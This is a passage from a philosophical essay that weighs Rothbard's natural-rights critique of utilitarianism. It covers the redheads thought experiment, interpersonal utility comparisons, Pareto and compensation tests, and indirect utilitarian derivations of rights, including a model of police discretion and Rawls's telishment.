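Total utility is higher with the executions than without them. Rothbard denied that anyone can add up different people's gains and losses, so he is arguing here on his opponents' terms. Gordon thinks the example is a serious objection to utilitarianism, and perhaps a fatal one.

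He also repeats Caplan's version, which measures gains and losses by what people would pay. If six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it, the Nazis outbid their victims by $5.4 trillion. Money is an especially bad measure here, because a victim who owns nothing can bid nothing for his life. But a better measure wouldn't remove the problem, since one could always imagine more Nazis. According to a comment on Econlib (2009), the example stipulates the facts, so one can dispute only whether the killing would then be acceptable. Gordon says some utilitarians accept such results.

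When Rothbard returned to the redheads in *The Ethics of Liberty*, he aimed the example at Mises, who also refused to add up people's satisfactions. Mises's only value judgment as a citizen was that most people should achieve their goals, which he took to be things like life, health and abundance. Rothbard replied that people have other goals. Swiss voters, for example, repeatedly subsidised farmers because they wanted a more agricultural country, even though they knew it would make them poorer. If a majority wants to kill redheads and is just as aware of the consequences, Mises seems to have no answer, since losing a few redheads would hardly affect production.

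The example is a stronger objection to this position than to adding up well-being. The sum at least includes the victims' losses, and if each of them lost 3,000 units, five victims would outweigh a million spectators. A theory based only on what the majority wants ignores how much the victims lose. Eshelman defends Mises by arguing that he really judged conduct by whether it preserves peaceful cooperation, which Eshelman thinks brings him closer to the natural-rights tradition than to Bentham or Mill.

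Utilitarians who do add up well-being have several ways to reverse the verdict:

| Reply | New total | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore pleasure in cruelty because it is wrong | −5,000 | The theory: well-being is no longer the only standard |
| Ignore pleasure in cruelty because it does not benefit the spectators | −5,000 | The account of well-being |
| Ignore preferences that rest on the belief about the Devil | −5,000 | The account of well-being |
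| Subtract 0.006 for each spectator, who now feels less safe | −1,000 | Only the sum |

**Malicious pleasures.** In a footnote he credits to Gordon, Rothbard says a utilitarian must count a desire to see an innocent person suffer as fully as a kind or harmless one. This is true of anyone who counts all pleasures, or all satisfied preferences. Suppose spectators enjoy watching an innocent person's execution. A utilitarian who excludes their pleasure because nobody has a right to enjoy a murder has assumed the right he meant to derive from well-being. A better reply is to deny that watching the execution improves anyone's life. Someone who believes in objective goods can say this, but has to argue for it, because the spectators think they are enjoying themselves.

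The discount on pleasure in cruelty also has to be total, because at any weight above zero, a large enough crowd makes the executions a net gain. If that pleasure counts for a tenth of its normal value, the executions produce a net loss of 4,000 units with one million spectators, but again a net gain of 5,000 with ten million.

**False beliefs.** The spectators want redheads dead because they believe redheads are agents of the Devil, and they might not want this if they knew the belief was false. If well-being consists in satisfying the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, the spectators may gain nothing from the killings. This reply doesn't help someone who identifies well-being with pleasure, because people can enjoy themselves while believing something false. It also doesn't cover Rothbard's later version, in which the majority simply hates redheads, because hatred need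 not rest on a factual mistake.

A simpler reply needs no change to the theory, because the utility test compares an institution with the available alternatives. If a football match would give each spectator 0.006 units, it would produce 6,000 in total without killing anyone, and the executions would fail the test. Rothbard could stipulate that this crowd enjoys nothing except executions, but then it would be unlike any crowd we know.

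A society that kills people for their hair colour may frighten many who aren't redheads. Parents with dark hair can have a red-haired child, and a majority that has killed one minority for pleasure may target another. In the example, an average loss of just over 0.005 units per spectator is enough to reverse the verdict. Yeager recommends asking of any proposal to sacrifice innocent people who would have the authority to do it, under what rules, and how it would affect everyone's habits and character. He thinks the redhead example is a problem only for an extreme act utilitarianism.

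A defence of Mises published by the Mises Institute likewise says that utilitarians judge general rules and moral codes, not isolated choices. But Rothbard's example, "Execute redheads wherever you find them", is a general rule, and the invented figures can just as well describe its effects. Asking, as Hayek did, which society would offer the best chances to a person picked at random doesn't help either. That person would have about five chances in a million of being a victim, so the expected loss is 0.005 units, less than the gain of 0.01.

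The utilitarian verdict therefore depends on how large the wider effects are. Gordon recalls the philosopher Philippa Foot's remark that utilitarians, when they meet a counterexample, immediately start talking about side effects. In a real society these effects would very probably be large enough to condemn the executions. But if Rothbard stipulates that the majority feels perfectly safe, the total returns to +5,000. The reply also has the odd implication that killing five people is wrong only because it makes their neighbours slightly nervous.

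Yeager answers that nobody could know that all the bad effects were absent. If we assume that an act has the best overall consequences, then calling it right on utilitarian grounds is a tautology. His answer is a good reason to distrust anyone who proposes such a killing. It is less useful for deciding what makes the killing wrong, because a hypothetical case can help with that question even if nobody ever faces it.

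Yeager developed his position in a later book, *Ethics as Social Science*, which Roderick Long, a philosopher sympathetic to natural rights, reviewed (Long 2003). In the book, Yeager objects that critics of utilitarianism treat their intuitions about particular cases as scientific observations that a theory has to fit, when they may be prejudices. Long replies that intuitions can count as evidence if people test them against their other beliefs. He compares this to doing a crossword, where any answer may have to change to fit the others. Whether the example of the redheads refutes utilitarianism depends largely on who is right about intuitions.

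Yeager has a point, because the spectators presumably find it obvious that redheads should die. But their conviction would do badly in Long's test. They would be unlikely to accept that a red-haired majority could execute them for having dark hair, and they would struggle to name a difference that mattered. The belief that nobody should kill people for entertainment fits much better with most people's other beliefs. Yeager also relies on one value judgment he can't prove, that happiness is better than misery, so he can't easily reject this belief just because it is unproved.

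### The stolen hula hoop and the sale of slaves

The last objection comes from a paper Rothbard gave at a conference in January 1973. Suppose a customer is about to buy a hula hoop for $1 when he learns that the retailer stole it. Economists who favour free exchange must then say who owns the hoop. If they let the retailer sell it, they approve of theft, and if they want him to return it, they rely on a view about who justly owns what. Rothbard adds that it isn't enough to say the victim is no thief, because someone still has to explain how the victim came to own the hoop.

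Gordon's *Introduction to the Second Edition* presents the charge that utilitarians cannot justify the initial assignment of property. Rothbard thinks that in practice they accept whatever the law declares. In *Justice and Property Rights* (Mises Institute), he imagines a government that wants to take property from one group of people and give it to another. Utilitarian economists will protest that this makes property insecure. But once the government has made the transfer, the same economists have to defend the new owners, because the law now protects them.

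In his next example, a government agrees to dissolve itself and abolish all taxes, but first it gives the whole of New York to the Rockefeller family and Massachusetts to the Kennedys. The families then charge everyone "rent", which is much like the old taxes. Someone who accepts legal titles as they stand can't object to this, or to a market in slaves if the masters bought their slaves legally and in good faith.

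This is a strong argument against treating every legal title as valid. It also works against economists who approve of a change only if everyone agrees to it, or if the winners could compensate the losers. Both rules start from what people already have, so they imply that a slaveholder is entitled to keep his slaves until somebody pays him for them. When the British Parliament debated compensation for slaveholders, Benjamin Pearson remarked that he "had thought it was the slaves who should have been compensated". Rothbard also quotes the economist James Buchanan, who admitted defending the status quo even though he did not like it.

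But utilitarians don't have to accept existing legal titles. Bentham's rule that lawmakers should abolish harmful rights covers property titles too. A utilitarian can condemn slavery because of the harm it does to the enslaved, and oppose the handover of New York because it would put millions of people at the mercy of one landlord. A utilitarian can also support returning the hula hoop to its owner, because letting thieves sell what they stole would make theft more profitable and ownership less secure.

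Rothbard himself reports that the economists Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz proposed assigning property titles so as to keep total transaction costs low. He considers this a bad criterion because he thinks nobody can add up different people's costs. But even if the criterion is bad, it lets an economist criticise what a government has done, so it is hard to see why he also says that utilitarians can only endorse the government's decision.

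The two approaches differ most over old thefts. According to Hospers, Rothbard would let the heirs of someone whose land was stolen take it back from the thief's heirs. A utilitarian would ask how long ago the theft was, who has built on the land since, and whether returning it would make other owners feel more or less secure. He might conclude that the present occupants should stay. Rothbard would object that this ratifies a theft, and in some cases he would be right.

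In the New York case, the utilitarian explanation is arguably the better one. Rothbard objects to the Rockefellers' title because they neither homesteaded the state nor bought it from people who had. If they had bought it fairly, as the company in Zwolinski's example did, their title would pass Rothbard's test, although their tenants would face the same landlord. Hospers thinks many readers would hesitate to accept Rothbard's rules about land if they expected most of it to end up with a few owners. He came to expect the opposite only after reading a work of economic history.

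Slavery is a harder problem for the utilitarian, because he has to condemn it by comparing what the slaves lose with what other people gain. In any real slave society, that comparison clearly condemns slavery. But suppose that five slaves lose 1,000 units each while a million distant customers gain 0.01 each from cheaper sugar. The total gain is then larger than the total loss, as in the redheads example. The customers needn't be cruel or mistaken, so the utilitarian has no malicious pleasure or false belief to discount.

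Only the problem of the redheads therefore stands as an objection, and it counts against any theory that lets enough small benefits outweigh the killing or enslavement of a few people. It does not prove Rothbard's claim that rights are absolute, because someone who holds the threshold view can also say that no amount of entertainment or cheap sugar justifies such treatment, and still allow a court to make a reluctant witness testify when a life depends on it.

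## Whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss

In the redhead calculations, each victim lost 1,000 units of well-being and each spectator gained 0.01. Rothbard thought such calculations were meaningless because no unit exists for measuring one person's satisfaction against another's. If he was right, the utility test fails in cases far more ordinary than executions.

Suppose a town taxes each of its 1,000 residents $10 and spends the $10,000 on a treatment that saves the life of one of them, Ruth, who has $2,000 and can't borrow more. Most people would say that the tax does more good than harm. They would then be judging that Ruth's gain is larger than the other 999 residents' $10 losses put together, which means comparing her well-being with theirs. Almost every institution imposes some loss on somebody, so anyone who applies the utility test seems to need such comparisons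 all the time.

Economists used to freely weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Rothbard describes how Arthur Pigou and others defended progressive income taxes this way. They reasoned that because a man cares less about an extra dollar as his income grows, a dollar matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, so taking it from the rich man and giving it to the poor man raises total well-being. The British economist Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that this conclusion compares two people, while the premise is only about one person at different incomes. A rich miser might care more about his last dollar than a poor monk does about his first. Robbins regarded such comparisons as ethical judgments, though he was willing to assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction.

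Rothbard rejected even this assumption, arguing that "equal" means nothing without a unit. That is too quick, since we can lay two sticks side by side and see that they are equally long without a ruler. The difficulty seems to be that we have no similar way to compare two people's satisfactions.

### Two tests that avoid comparing people

Some economists who accepted Robbins's objection looked for tests that didn't need comparisons between people. Under the Pareto test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Rothbard calls this the unanimity rule. Ruth's tax doesn't pass if even one taxpayer would rather keep his $10. But once the town has the tax, abolishing it doesn't pass either, because Ruth would die. So the test doesn't rank either situation above the other.

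The compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, is more permissive. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. Ruth would need $9,990 to compensate her neighbours and has only $2,000, so the tax fails. It would pass if she had enough money, but then she could have bought the treatment herself without the tax. Repeal fails as well, because the neighbours would save only $9,990 between them, which is presumably too little to compensate Ruth for losing her life. Both the tax and its repeal fail because Ruth's savings limit what she can pay but not what she would accept in exchange for her life.

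Rothbard's objection about the slaveholders applies here too, because the Pareto test protects whatever people already have. In the town, the taxpayers could use it to block the tax, and Ruth could use it to block the repeal. Rothbard would ask who had a right to the $10 to begin with.

Rothbard thinks the compensation test has this fault and others. If smoke from a railway damages a farm, economists usually measure the farmer's loss by the market price of the land. But the farmer may be attached to the land in a way that the price doesn't reflect, and asking him won't help, since he may exaggerate. Rothbard adds that a single militant anarchist, whose grievance against government no payment could settle, would defeat the compensation argument for any government action. And as he had pointed out in 1956, the losers remain worse off if the winners don't actually pay them.

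The farmer is a good example of why exact compensation is so difficult, but outsiders can still know something about his loss. If he has turned down offers at the market price, they know the land is worth at least that much to him.

### Preference shown in action

Rothbard thought that economists could still say something about welfare if they considered only *demonstrated preference*, the preference a person shows by choosing one thing over another. A woman who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film shows that she preferred the concert. She doesn't show how much she preferred it, or that she would choose it again next week, because tastes change. Her answer to a questionnaire can't replace this evidence, because she isn't facing the choice when she answers and may not be telling the truth.

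Suppose a baker sells a customer a loaf for $3. The trade shows that the baker prefers the $3 and the customer prefers the loaf. Both expect to gain, and nobody has to compare their gains to know this. Rothbard takes the free market to consist of all such voluntary exchanges, so he concludes that it always raises "social utility" by the Pareto test.

If the government forbids the sale, the baker and the customer lose, while the officials who wanted the ban presumably gain. Since nobody can weigh these gains and losses against each other, economists can't say that the ban has raised social utility. Rothbard applies the same argument to taxes. If everyone would have paid for Ruth's treatment anyway, the town would not have needed to force them, so somebody must be losing. One reluctant taxpayer is enough for the argument to hold, even if he is a millionaire and the other 998 people are delighted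 to help. Because taxes fund governments, Rothbard concludes that no act of government can ever raise social utility.

The economist William Baumol argued that people may want the government to tax them. Each of Ruth's neighbours might be glad to pay $10 provided everyone else pays too. Rothbard replied that people who really felt this way would pay without being forced. This is doubtful, because $10 alone buys no treatment, so a neighbour who expects others not to pay may not pay either, even though he would rather pay along with everyone else than let Ruth die. Rothbard's better reply is that the Pareto test requires unanimity, and Baumol can't know that every resident feels this way.

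### Who counts as a loser

Exchanges also affect people who take no part in them. The economist Melvin Reder had worried that, because of envy, we could not say that welfare rises even when everyone has more of everything. Rothbard answered that an envious man has not shown his envy in action, and that his complaints might be a joke or a lie. But this replaces Pareto's requirement that nobody be worse off with the weaker requirement that nobody has shown by his choices that he is worse off.

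Some third parties do demonstrate a preference against an exchange. Suppose a grocer is about to lose half his customers to a new shop across the street and offers its owner $5,000 to open somewhere else. His offer demonstrates his preference about as clearly as any action could, and if she refuses, he still loses the customers. Rothbard can exclude smoke and noise because he regards them as invasions of property and therefore not part of the free market, but he can't exclude the grocer's loss on that ground, because the grocer doesn't own his customers.

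Fegley and Israel (2024), in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, quote a later passage in which Rothbard grants that historians may know that envious neighbours lose. He insists that economists must still say social utility has risen, because they may consider only demonstrated preference. His conclusion is therefore about what he allows economists to count, and some people may still be worse off.

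Rothbard is less strict about people who want to trade but can't. If the government stops a baker and a customer from trading, they haven't demonstrated a preference for the exchange, because it never took place. Rothbard says they lose because they would otherwise have traded, which is a claim about a hypothetical choice. That is reasonable, but so is the claim that the grocer loses. Megger (2024) also concludes that demonstrated preference is not enough to support what Rothbard and his followers say about welfare.

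Regret limits the argument in another way. A man who pays $8,000 for a used car expects to gain, but he may regret it when the engine fails a week later. Fegley and Israel accept this, and say that Rothbard compared only the options open to a person at the moment of choice. They quote an example from Jeffrey Herbener, another of Rothbard's defenders, about a man who dislikes some of the conversation at a dinner with friends but stays until the end. An economist can say that he preferred staying to leaving at every point, but not that the evening left him better off. On this reading, people's lives might get steadily worse while each of their exchanges raised social utility.

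Fegley and Israel also discuss a blackmailer who demands $1 million to keep a secret. The victim prefers paying to exposure, although he would be better off if the blackmailer had never approached him. They answer that gossip violates nobody's rights, so the relevant alternative to paying is that the blackmailer gossips. But a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber also prefers paying to the alternative. The difference is that the robber has no right to carry out his threat. The claim that free exchange benefits both sides therefore depends on a theory of rights, so it can't independently support that theory.

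### Whether interference can be shown to do harm

If nobody can compare gains with losses, economists can't say that Ruth's tax lowers social utility either. Bryan Caplan made this objection in 1999. Wysocki and Dominiak (2024), in *Social welfare, interventionism, and indeterminacy*, quote his conclusion that Rothbard's test justifies "agnosticism about—not denial of—the benefits" of the state. They also quote Rothbard's 1976 admission that economists cannot say that any state action decreases social utility.

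Wysocki and Dominiak defend Rothbard by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Economists might not know whether an intervention raises social utility, lowers it or leaves it the same. Or they might know that social utility does not rise, but not whether it falls or stays the same. Wysocki and Dominiak think Rothbard meant the second kind. He wrote that we can say social utility has risen only if nobody loses, and they infer that it has not risen when somebody loses.

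This doesn't follow, just as being unable to say that the number of stars is even doesn't show that it is odd. Wysocki and Dominiak add that Rothbard would otherwise contradict himself within a page. That may be a good reason to accept their reading of him, but it doesn't show that he is right.

One could instead define a rise in social utility as a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. Under that definition, Ruth's tax doesn't raise social utility, but neither does repealing it. Rothbard's result about exchange doesn't help him choose between keeping the tax and repealing it, because it compares making a sale with not making one, rather than a town that has the tax with a town that doesn't. He said that his conclusions by themselves implied no plea for laissez-faire. His case for repealing the tax has to come from his theory of rights.

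Utilitarians can't take much comfort from this, because if comparisons are impossible, they have no verdict on the tax either.

### Comparisons people make anyway

Rothbard's denial that we can compare different people's well-being is hard to reconcile with how people treat one another. In *Rationality, Welfare, and Liberty*, Lester defends both the free market and rough comparisons of well-being. He points out that we rarely doubt that one person suffers more from a broken leg than another does from a scratched knee. Rothbard might say that someone who accepts a scratch to save a friend's leg could simply be following his own preference. Lester replies that without comparisons we would never give something up because another person would appreciate it more, since we would be certain of our own loss and know nothing of the other person's gain.

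The economist John Harsanyi gave a more everyday example, which Yeager repeats in his chapter of Block and Rockwell's *Man, Economy, and Liberty* (1988). Harsanyi has a small present in his pocket and meets two five-year-old boys, one who delights in little things and one who is morose and hard to cheer up. He would give it to the cheerful boy, unless he thought presents might make the morose one happier in the long run. He could be wrong about either boy, but he could learn from how they behave.

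In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng looks for something closer to a unit of happiness. He takes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth the idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If one such step counts the same for everybody, gains and losses can be added by counting steps. That assumption is open to question, though, because a person who notices finer differences would have more steps between misery and bliss.

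Rough comparisons are enough for lopsided cases like Ruth's, but they are much less useful for setting a tax rate. Allowing comparisons doesn't settle the dispute over redistribution, because taxes and transfers also affect what people produce and how they behave. Lester, for example, accepts that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but still argues that free markets serve well-being best.

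### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

Harsanyi proposed turning a comparison between people into a choice for one person. The chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, with that person's tastes as well as position. He argued that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of everyone in it. The post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his description of this average as the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

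In the town, each resident would have one chance in 1,000 of being Ruth. Suppose that losing $10 lowers a person's well-being by 1 unit and dying lowers it by 50,000 (invented figures). The tax then takes 1 unit from each resident and prevents an expected loss of 50. People make a similar choice when they pay extra for a safer car.

The chooser still has to compare people. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that a choice that combines many people's different preferences reflects nobody's point of view. Yeager could not see why this mattered, since the chooser wants institutions that let all sorts of people succeed by their own standards. But the chooser has to decide whether $10 means more to the miser than to the monk, and cannot settle that from either man's own preferences.

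A second dispute is about risk. The philosopher James Sterba imagined people with equal chances of being rich or poor under two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Utility if rich | Utility if poor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 10 | 32.5 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Sterba thought a cautious person might reasonably choose B, despite its lower average, to avoid the worst outcome. Harsanyi had already objected that a similar argument by the economist Amartya Sen counted caution twice, and Yeager applies this objection to Sterba. Harsanyi drew his utility numbers from people's choices among gambles. If someone would accept a sure outcome in place of a 60% chance of the best possible result and a 40% chance of the worst, that outcome gets 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A cautious person accepts less in exchange for certainty, so the numbers already reflect the caution.

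Yeager, who admitted that he kept changing his mind about this, concluded in Block and Rockwell's volume that Harsanyi and Sterba may have meant different things by utility. If the numbers measure felt satisfaction rather than preferences among gambles, it is not irrational to accept a lower average in return for a smaller risk of misery. The difference matters for the utility test because a number drawn from gambles may not measure how well a life goes.

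Hayek, who avoided putting numbers on utility, wanted rules that would give any person picked at random the best chance of using his own knowledge for his own purposes. He suggested that the best society is the one where we would place our children if a lottery decided their positions in it. Yeager thought that Harsanyi's test and Hayek's are much the same in practice, because nobody can measure average utility and people can only compare whole sets of institutions. Hayek's test requires a parent to be impartial, but he must still decide how much a small chance of a terrible position matters compared with a large chance of a good one.

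### Asking people how satisfied they are

Many researchers now ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, commonly from 0 to 10, and compare the average answers of different groups. Rothbard distrusted questionnaires partly because anyone who hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate. That worry applies less to anonymous surveys, where people usually gain nothing by lying. The answers also fit other evidence. For example, unemployed people and people in poor health report lower satisfaction on average.

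The answers are still hard to compare. Two equally satisfied people may answer 7 and 8. Such differences matter less in large samples if they are unrelated to what the researcher is studying, but they can distort comparisons between countries where people speak different languages or differ in how much they avoid extreme answers. The steps on the scale may also be unequal. If one person moves from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7, the average stays the same, but total well-being stays the same only if the two steps are the same size. People also adapt, so a man who has been ill for years may give the same answer as he did before his illness, either because he is as satisfied as he was then or because he now expects less.

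Saving a life raises a further difficulty, because researchers must decide what level of satisfaction is no better than being dead, and they can't survey the dead. Suppose Ruth would live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7. If that level is 0, the treatment is worth 30 × 7 = 210 points. If it is 2, the treatment is worth 30 × 5 = 150. A $10 tax would probably reduce the town's total satisfaction by far less than either figure, although the effect on each resident would be too small for any survey to detect. But if the treatment were so expensive that everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.18 for a year, the town would lose 180 points, and whether the treatment produced a net gain would depend on which level the researchers had chosen.

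## Deriving rights from well-being through general rules

People who can compare one another's gains and losses only roughly will get many individual cases wrong. Indirect utilitarians turn this weakness into an argument for rights:

1. An institution is good to the extent that people's lives go well under it.
2. To live well, people need to be safe from attack and theft, and they need to know roughly what others will do.
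3. Anyone who decides case by case whether to interfere with a person will make many mistakes, because he knows only some of the facts and may favour himself.
4. Even when he decides correctly, other people feel less safe, because they can't predict when he will interfere with them.
5. So people live better if everyone, including officials, treats certain claims as settled and doesn't reopen them in each case. These claims are rights.

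Only the first step is a value judgement. The next three are claims about how people live and behave, so evidence could show that they are false, or true of only some rights.

### Why security comes first

Mill's *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), gives the classic version of this derivation. Mill held that a person has a right to something when society ought to protect him in having it, and he could give "no other reason than general utility" for why society ought to. In one of his examples, a man who earns £300 a year in his profession has a right to compete for customers without interference but no right to the £300, because society hasn't undertaken to keep him in business. If he instead owns £10,000 of stock that pays 3%, he has a right to £300 a year, because society has taken on an obligation to pay it.

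On this definition, even the right not to be robbed includes a claim to protection, and somebody has to pay for the police and the courts, so anyone who derives rights as Mill did already has a reason for some taxation. The economic journalist Henry Hazlitt also derived rights from well-being but tried to exclude positive rights. Hazlitt (1964), in *Rights*, called the "right to a job" a pseudo-right because the people who assert it rarely explain whose duty it is to provide the job. This is a fair complaint about slogans, but a law can specify which ministry has the duty and which tax pays for it. Whether people should have a firm right to schooling, for example, then depends on whether they would live better with it.

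Mill thought general utility could explain the outrage people feel when somebody violates a right, even though it may seem too weak a reason. He argued that security is an unusual kind of benefit. People can do without most goods or replace them, but not security, because nothing they have is worth much beyond the present moment if any stronger neighbour can take it. He also traced the outrage to the desire, which people share with other animals, to hit back when something hurts them. People also sympathise with other victims and understand that an attack on one person's security threatens everyone's. In his view, these together make the feeling so strong that rights seem absolute.

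The point about security is a reason to protect rights, whereas the point about hitting back only explains why people care about them so much. Mill warned that the origin of a feeling doesn't settle whether people should act on it. The same warning applies to Allan's (2023) defence of his position, *Can Utilitarianism Ground Human Rights?*, which argues that the great charters of rights, from Magna Carta to the American Declaration of Independence, came from people suffering under arbitrary imprisonment, crushing taxes and mock trials. That history explains why people demanded these rights, but a prisoner may demand a fair trial because he is miserable and be entitled to one for some other reason.

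Mill also argued that appeals to justice alone can't settle disputes, because principles of justice conflict. Some people think everyone should pay the same percentage of their income in tax, and others think the rich should pay a higher percentage. One could also defend charging everyone the same sum, as clubs do. Mill thought each view rested on a real principle of justice and that only utility could decide between them. People disagree about the utility of taxes too, but they can at least look for evidence about what each tax does.

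### How firm a derived right can be

Writers who derive rights from well-being disagree about how firm the rights should be. Hazlitt thought few rights, if any, were absolute, since freedom of speech, for example, doesn't cover slander. But within such limits he wanted rights to be inviolable, because "the highest and only permanent utility comes from an unyielding adherence to principle". Some philosophers speak of *prima facie* rights, which hold unless something weightier opposes them. Hazlitt found this too imprecise and wanted moral philosophers to state the limits of a right as carefully as lawyers do. Yeager, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, described Hazlitt's position as adherence to principles "almost without exception".

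Mill, who thought one might have to steal medicine to save a life, described such exceptions differently. He observed that people usually say that what is normally just isn't just in such a case, rather than that justice must give way, which spares them from praising an injustice. This makes rights look absolute, but only because people redefine them afterward. A pharmacist whose medicine was taken might reasonably ask whether he had a right to it before it was taken. Hazlitt's approach gives him fairer warning by listing limits in advance, although no list can cover every emergency.

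The philosopher R. M. Hare was willing to call rights *prima facie*. In his chapter of Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), he divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people make most of their decisions by following simple general principles, including rights, without calculating. At the critical level, they choose those principles by giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests. In Hare's example, Tom badly wants to sleep with Ann, who would slightly prefer not to. Someone who compared only these two desires would favour Tom. But Ann has a right to refuse, and Hare thinks the law should protect it, because people's interests are better served overall when everyone accepts a principle that gives her this right.

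Many readers will think this is the wrong reason, and that Ann's refusal should settle the matter whatever the principle's effects. But Hare's explanation is much better than a direct comparison of desires, because it implies that neither Tom nor a court should make that comparison. If other people could claim someone's body by wanting it enough, everyone would have reason to be afraid. Hare also wanted people to be extremely reluctant to override rights, and to feel bad if they did.

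John Mackie, the philosopher Hare was answering, objected that this kind of critical thinking requires the knowledge of a god. He argued that nobody can put himself in the position of everyone a principle affects, so the calculation would be guesswork. This objection threatens the whole proposal, because if people know too little to judge single cases, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to judge rules that cover millions of cases.

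People can judge general rules better than individual cases partly because rules leave records. Legislators can find out how a rule has worked elsewhere, take months to decide, and choose without knowing whom it will benefit in the next case. A police officer who must decide on the spot can do none of this. But a mistaken rule does more harm than a mistaken decision, because people repeat the mistake every time they apply it, which is a reason for caution. Yeager took from Hayek the view that existing institutions contain knowledge nobody has put into words, so people should reform them piece by piece rather than design a society from scratch. Still, long survival is weak evidence that an institution is good. Mill described social progress as a series of institutions that people once thought necessary and later condemned as tyranny, including slavery and serfdom.

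### Comparing whole institutions

L. W. Sumner, another contributor to Frey's volume, distinguished a moral theory's basic principles, which no other moral principle in the theory justifies, from the principles derived from them. By his definition, only rights are basic in a natural-rights theory. A utilitarian theory is based on well-being, so it has to derive any rights from that. It seemed to Sumner that utilitarians could do this, and he found the approach attractive because well-being might provide a test for telling genuine rights from claims that people merely assert.

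He gives two versions of the right to life that such a test might decide between. In the older version, the right protects a person's life, so even that person has a duty to preserve it and can't release others from the same duty. In the newer version, the right protects the person's control over their life, so they may let others end it. A defender of natural rights has to work out which version people have by nature. A utilitarian would compare what happens under each, including how much suffering terminally ill patients avoid and how often relatives press them to die. The answer might differ between a country with good hospitals and strict safeguards and a country with neither.

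The usual argument that rights can't be derived from utility is that many small gains can outweigh a terrible loss to one person, as in the redhead example. Gray (1984) states this objection in *Indirect Utility and Fundamental Rights* and then tries to answer it. He read Mill as an indirect utilitarian who had succeeded in grounding rights in utility. But judging rules instead of single decisions answers the objection only if the best rules never permit such a sacrifice.

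Yeager chose rules by comparing whole sets of institutions that could operate together. He asked what kind of society each set would produce and how well it would serve social cooperation, which he used as a working substitute for happiness.

Yeager defended even self-ownership this way. In a passage from his later book, which Gordon quotes in *In Defense of Misesian Ethics* (The Mises Review, 2001), he considers the same alternatives as Rothbard's argument by elimination but asks how well each would work. Yeager's argument therefore leaves room for other options, such as a limited self-ownership that permits some taxation, and he did accept taxation.

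The comparison can also show that a right is too strong. Yeager imagined people who demanded compensation for the slightest noise from their neighbours, and thought this would be a nerve-racking way to live. Most people put up with reasonable noise because they make some themselves. He did not need an imaginary contract to explain this, because each of them benefits from having tolerant neighbours.

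### A model of discretion

A simple model can show when a firm right does more good than letting officials decide case by case. Suppose people have a firm right that the police never enter their homes without consent. The alternative is discretion, under which officers may enter whenever they judge that it would do more good than harm. In a year they make *g* searches that really do more good than harm, each worth *G* units of well-being, and *b* mistaken ones, each costing *L*. Discretion also causes a loss of trust, *C*, because people worry about searches and stop calling the police when they need them. Compared with the firm right, discretion changes total well-being by

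*gG* − *bL* − *C*

so the firm right is better whenever *gG* is less than *bL* + *C*.

Suppose officers make 100 searches (again, invented figures). Ten of them uncover something as serious as a kidnapped child and are worth 20 units each. The other 90 only frighten a family and cost 5 units each:

10 × 20 − 90 × 5 = 200 − 450 = −250

Discretion loses by 250 even before we count the loss of trust, although each correct search does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Now suppose that a magistrate has to approve every search, and that she allows nine of the ten useful searches and only nine mistaken ones:

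9 × 20 − 9 × 5 = 180 − 45 = +135

Her searches do more good than a complete ban unless the loss of trust is greater than 135.

| Who decides | Correct searches | Mistaken searches | Cost of each mistake | Result before loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at the door | 10 | 90 | 5 | −250 |
| Magistrate | 9 | 9 | 5 | +135 |
| Magistrate, with more harmful mistakes | 9 | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| Somebody with a perfect detector | 10 | 0 | none | +200 |

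If we ignore trust, searches with these benefits and the smaller loss from a mistake are worthwhile when more than one in five is correct. The magistrate, who is right half the time, meets that standard, but the officers, who are right one time in ten, do not. If a mistake killed somebody, a loss of, say, 1,000 units, and a correct decision were still worth 20, the decision-maker would have to be right more than 98% of the time. That is a reason to make the right not to be killed much firmer than the right not to be searched.

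If rights are derived from well-being, how firm a right should be depends on facts, such as how often officials make mistakes, how much harm the mistakes do and how much trust people lose. Rothbard would object that people should not lose their privacy because the police have bought a better detector. A utilitarian can reply that living near such a detector is unpleasant and that the calculation should include this. But if people got used to the detector and felt safer, the utilitarian would have to accept that their right to privacy had become weaker.

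The magistrate's approval is itself part of a rule, so there are options between an absolute right and complete discretion. People can have a right not to be searched without a warrant, with the exception fixed in advance, as Hazlitt wanted. An officer may not decide for himself that a particular case is an exception.

The model leaves out a good deal. Officers with discretion will probably search more often over time, so *b* may not stay at 90. Someone who thinks no amount of benefit can outweigh certain violations will reject the calculation entirely.

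### Telishment

Critics of utilitarianism usually describe a single act. In 1947 the philosopher E. F. Carritt imagined that a very cruel crime had become common and that nobody could catch the criminals. He argued that a utilitarian would have to approve of framing and hanging an innocent man if everyone would think the man guilty and his death would deter the criminals.

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, replied by asking who would have the authority to do this. He invented an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges arrange to convict an innocent man if they think it would benefit society. The judges must first consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, and they may act only during a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with.

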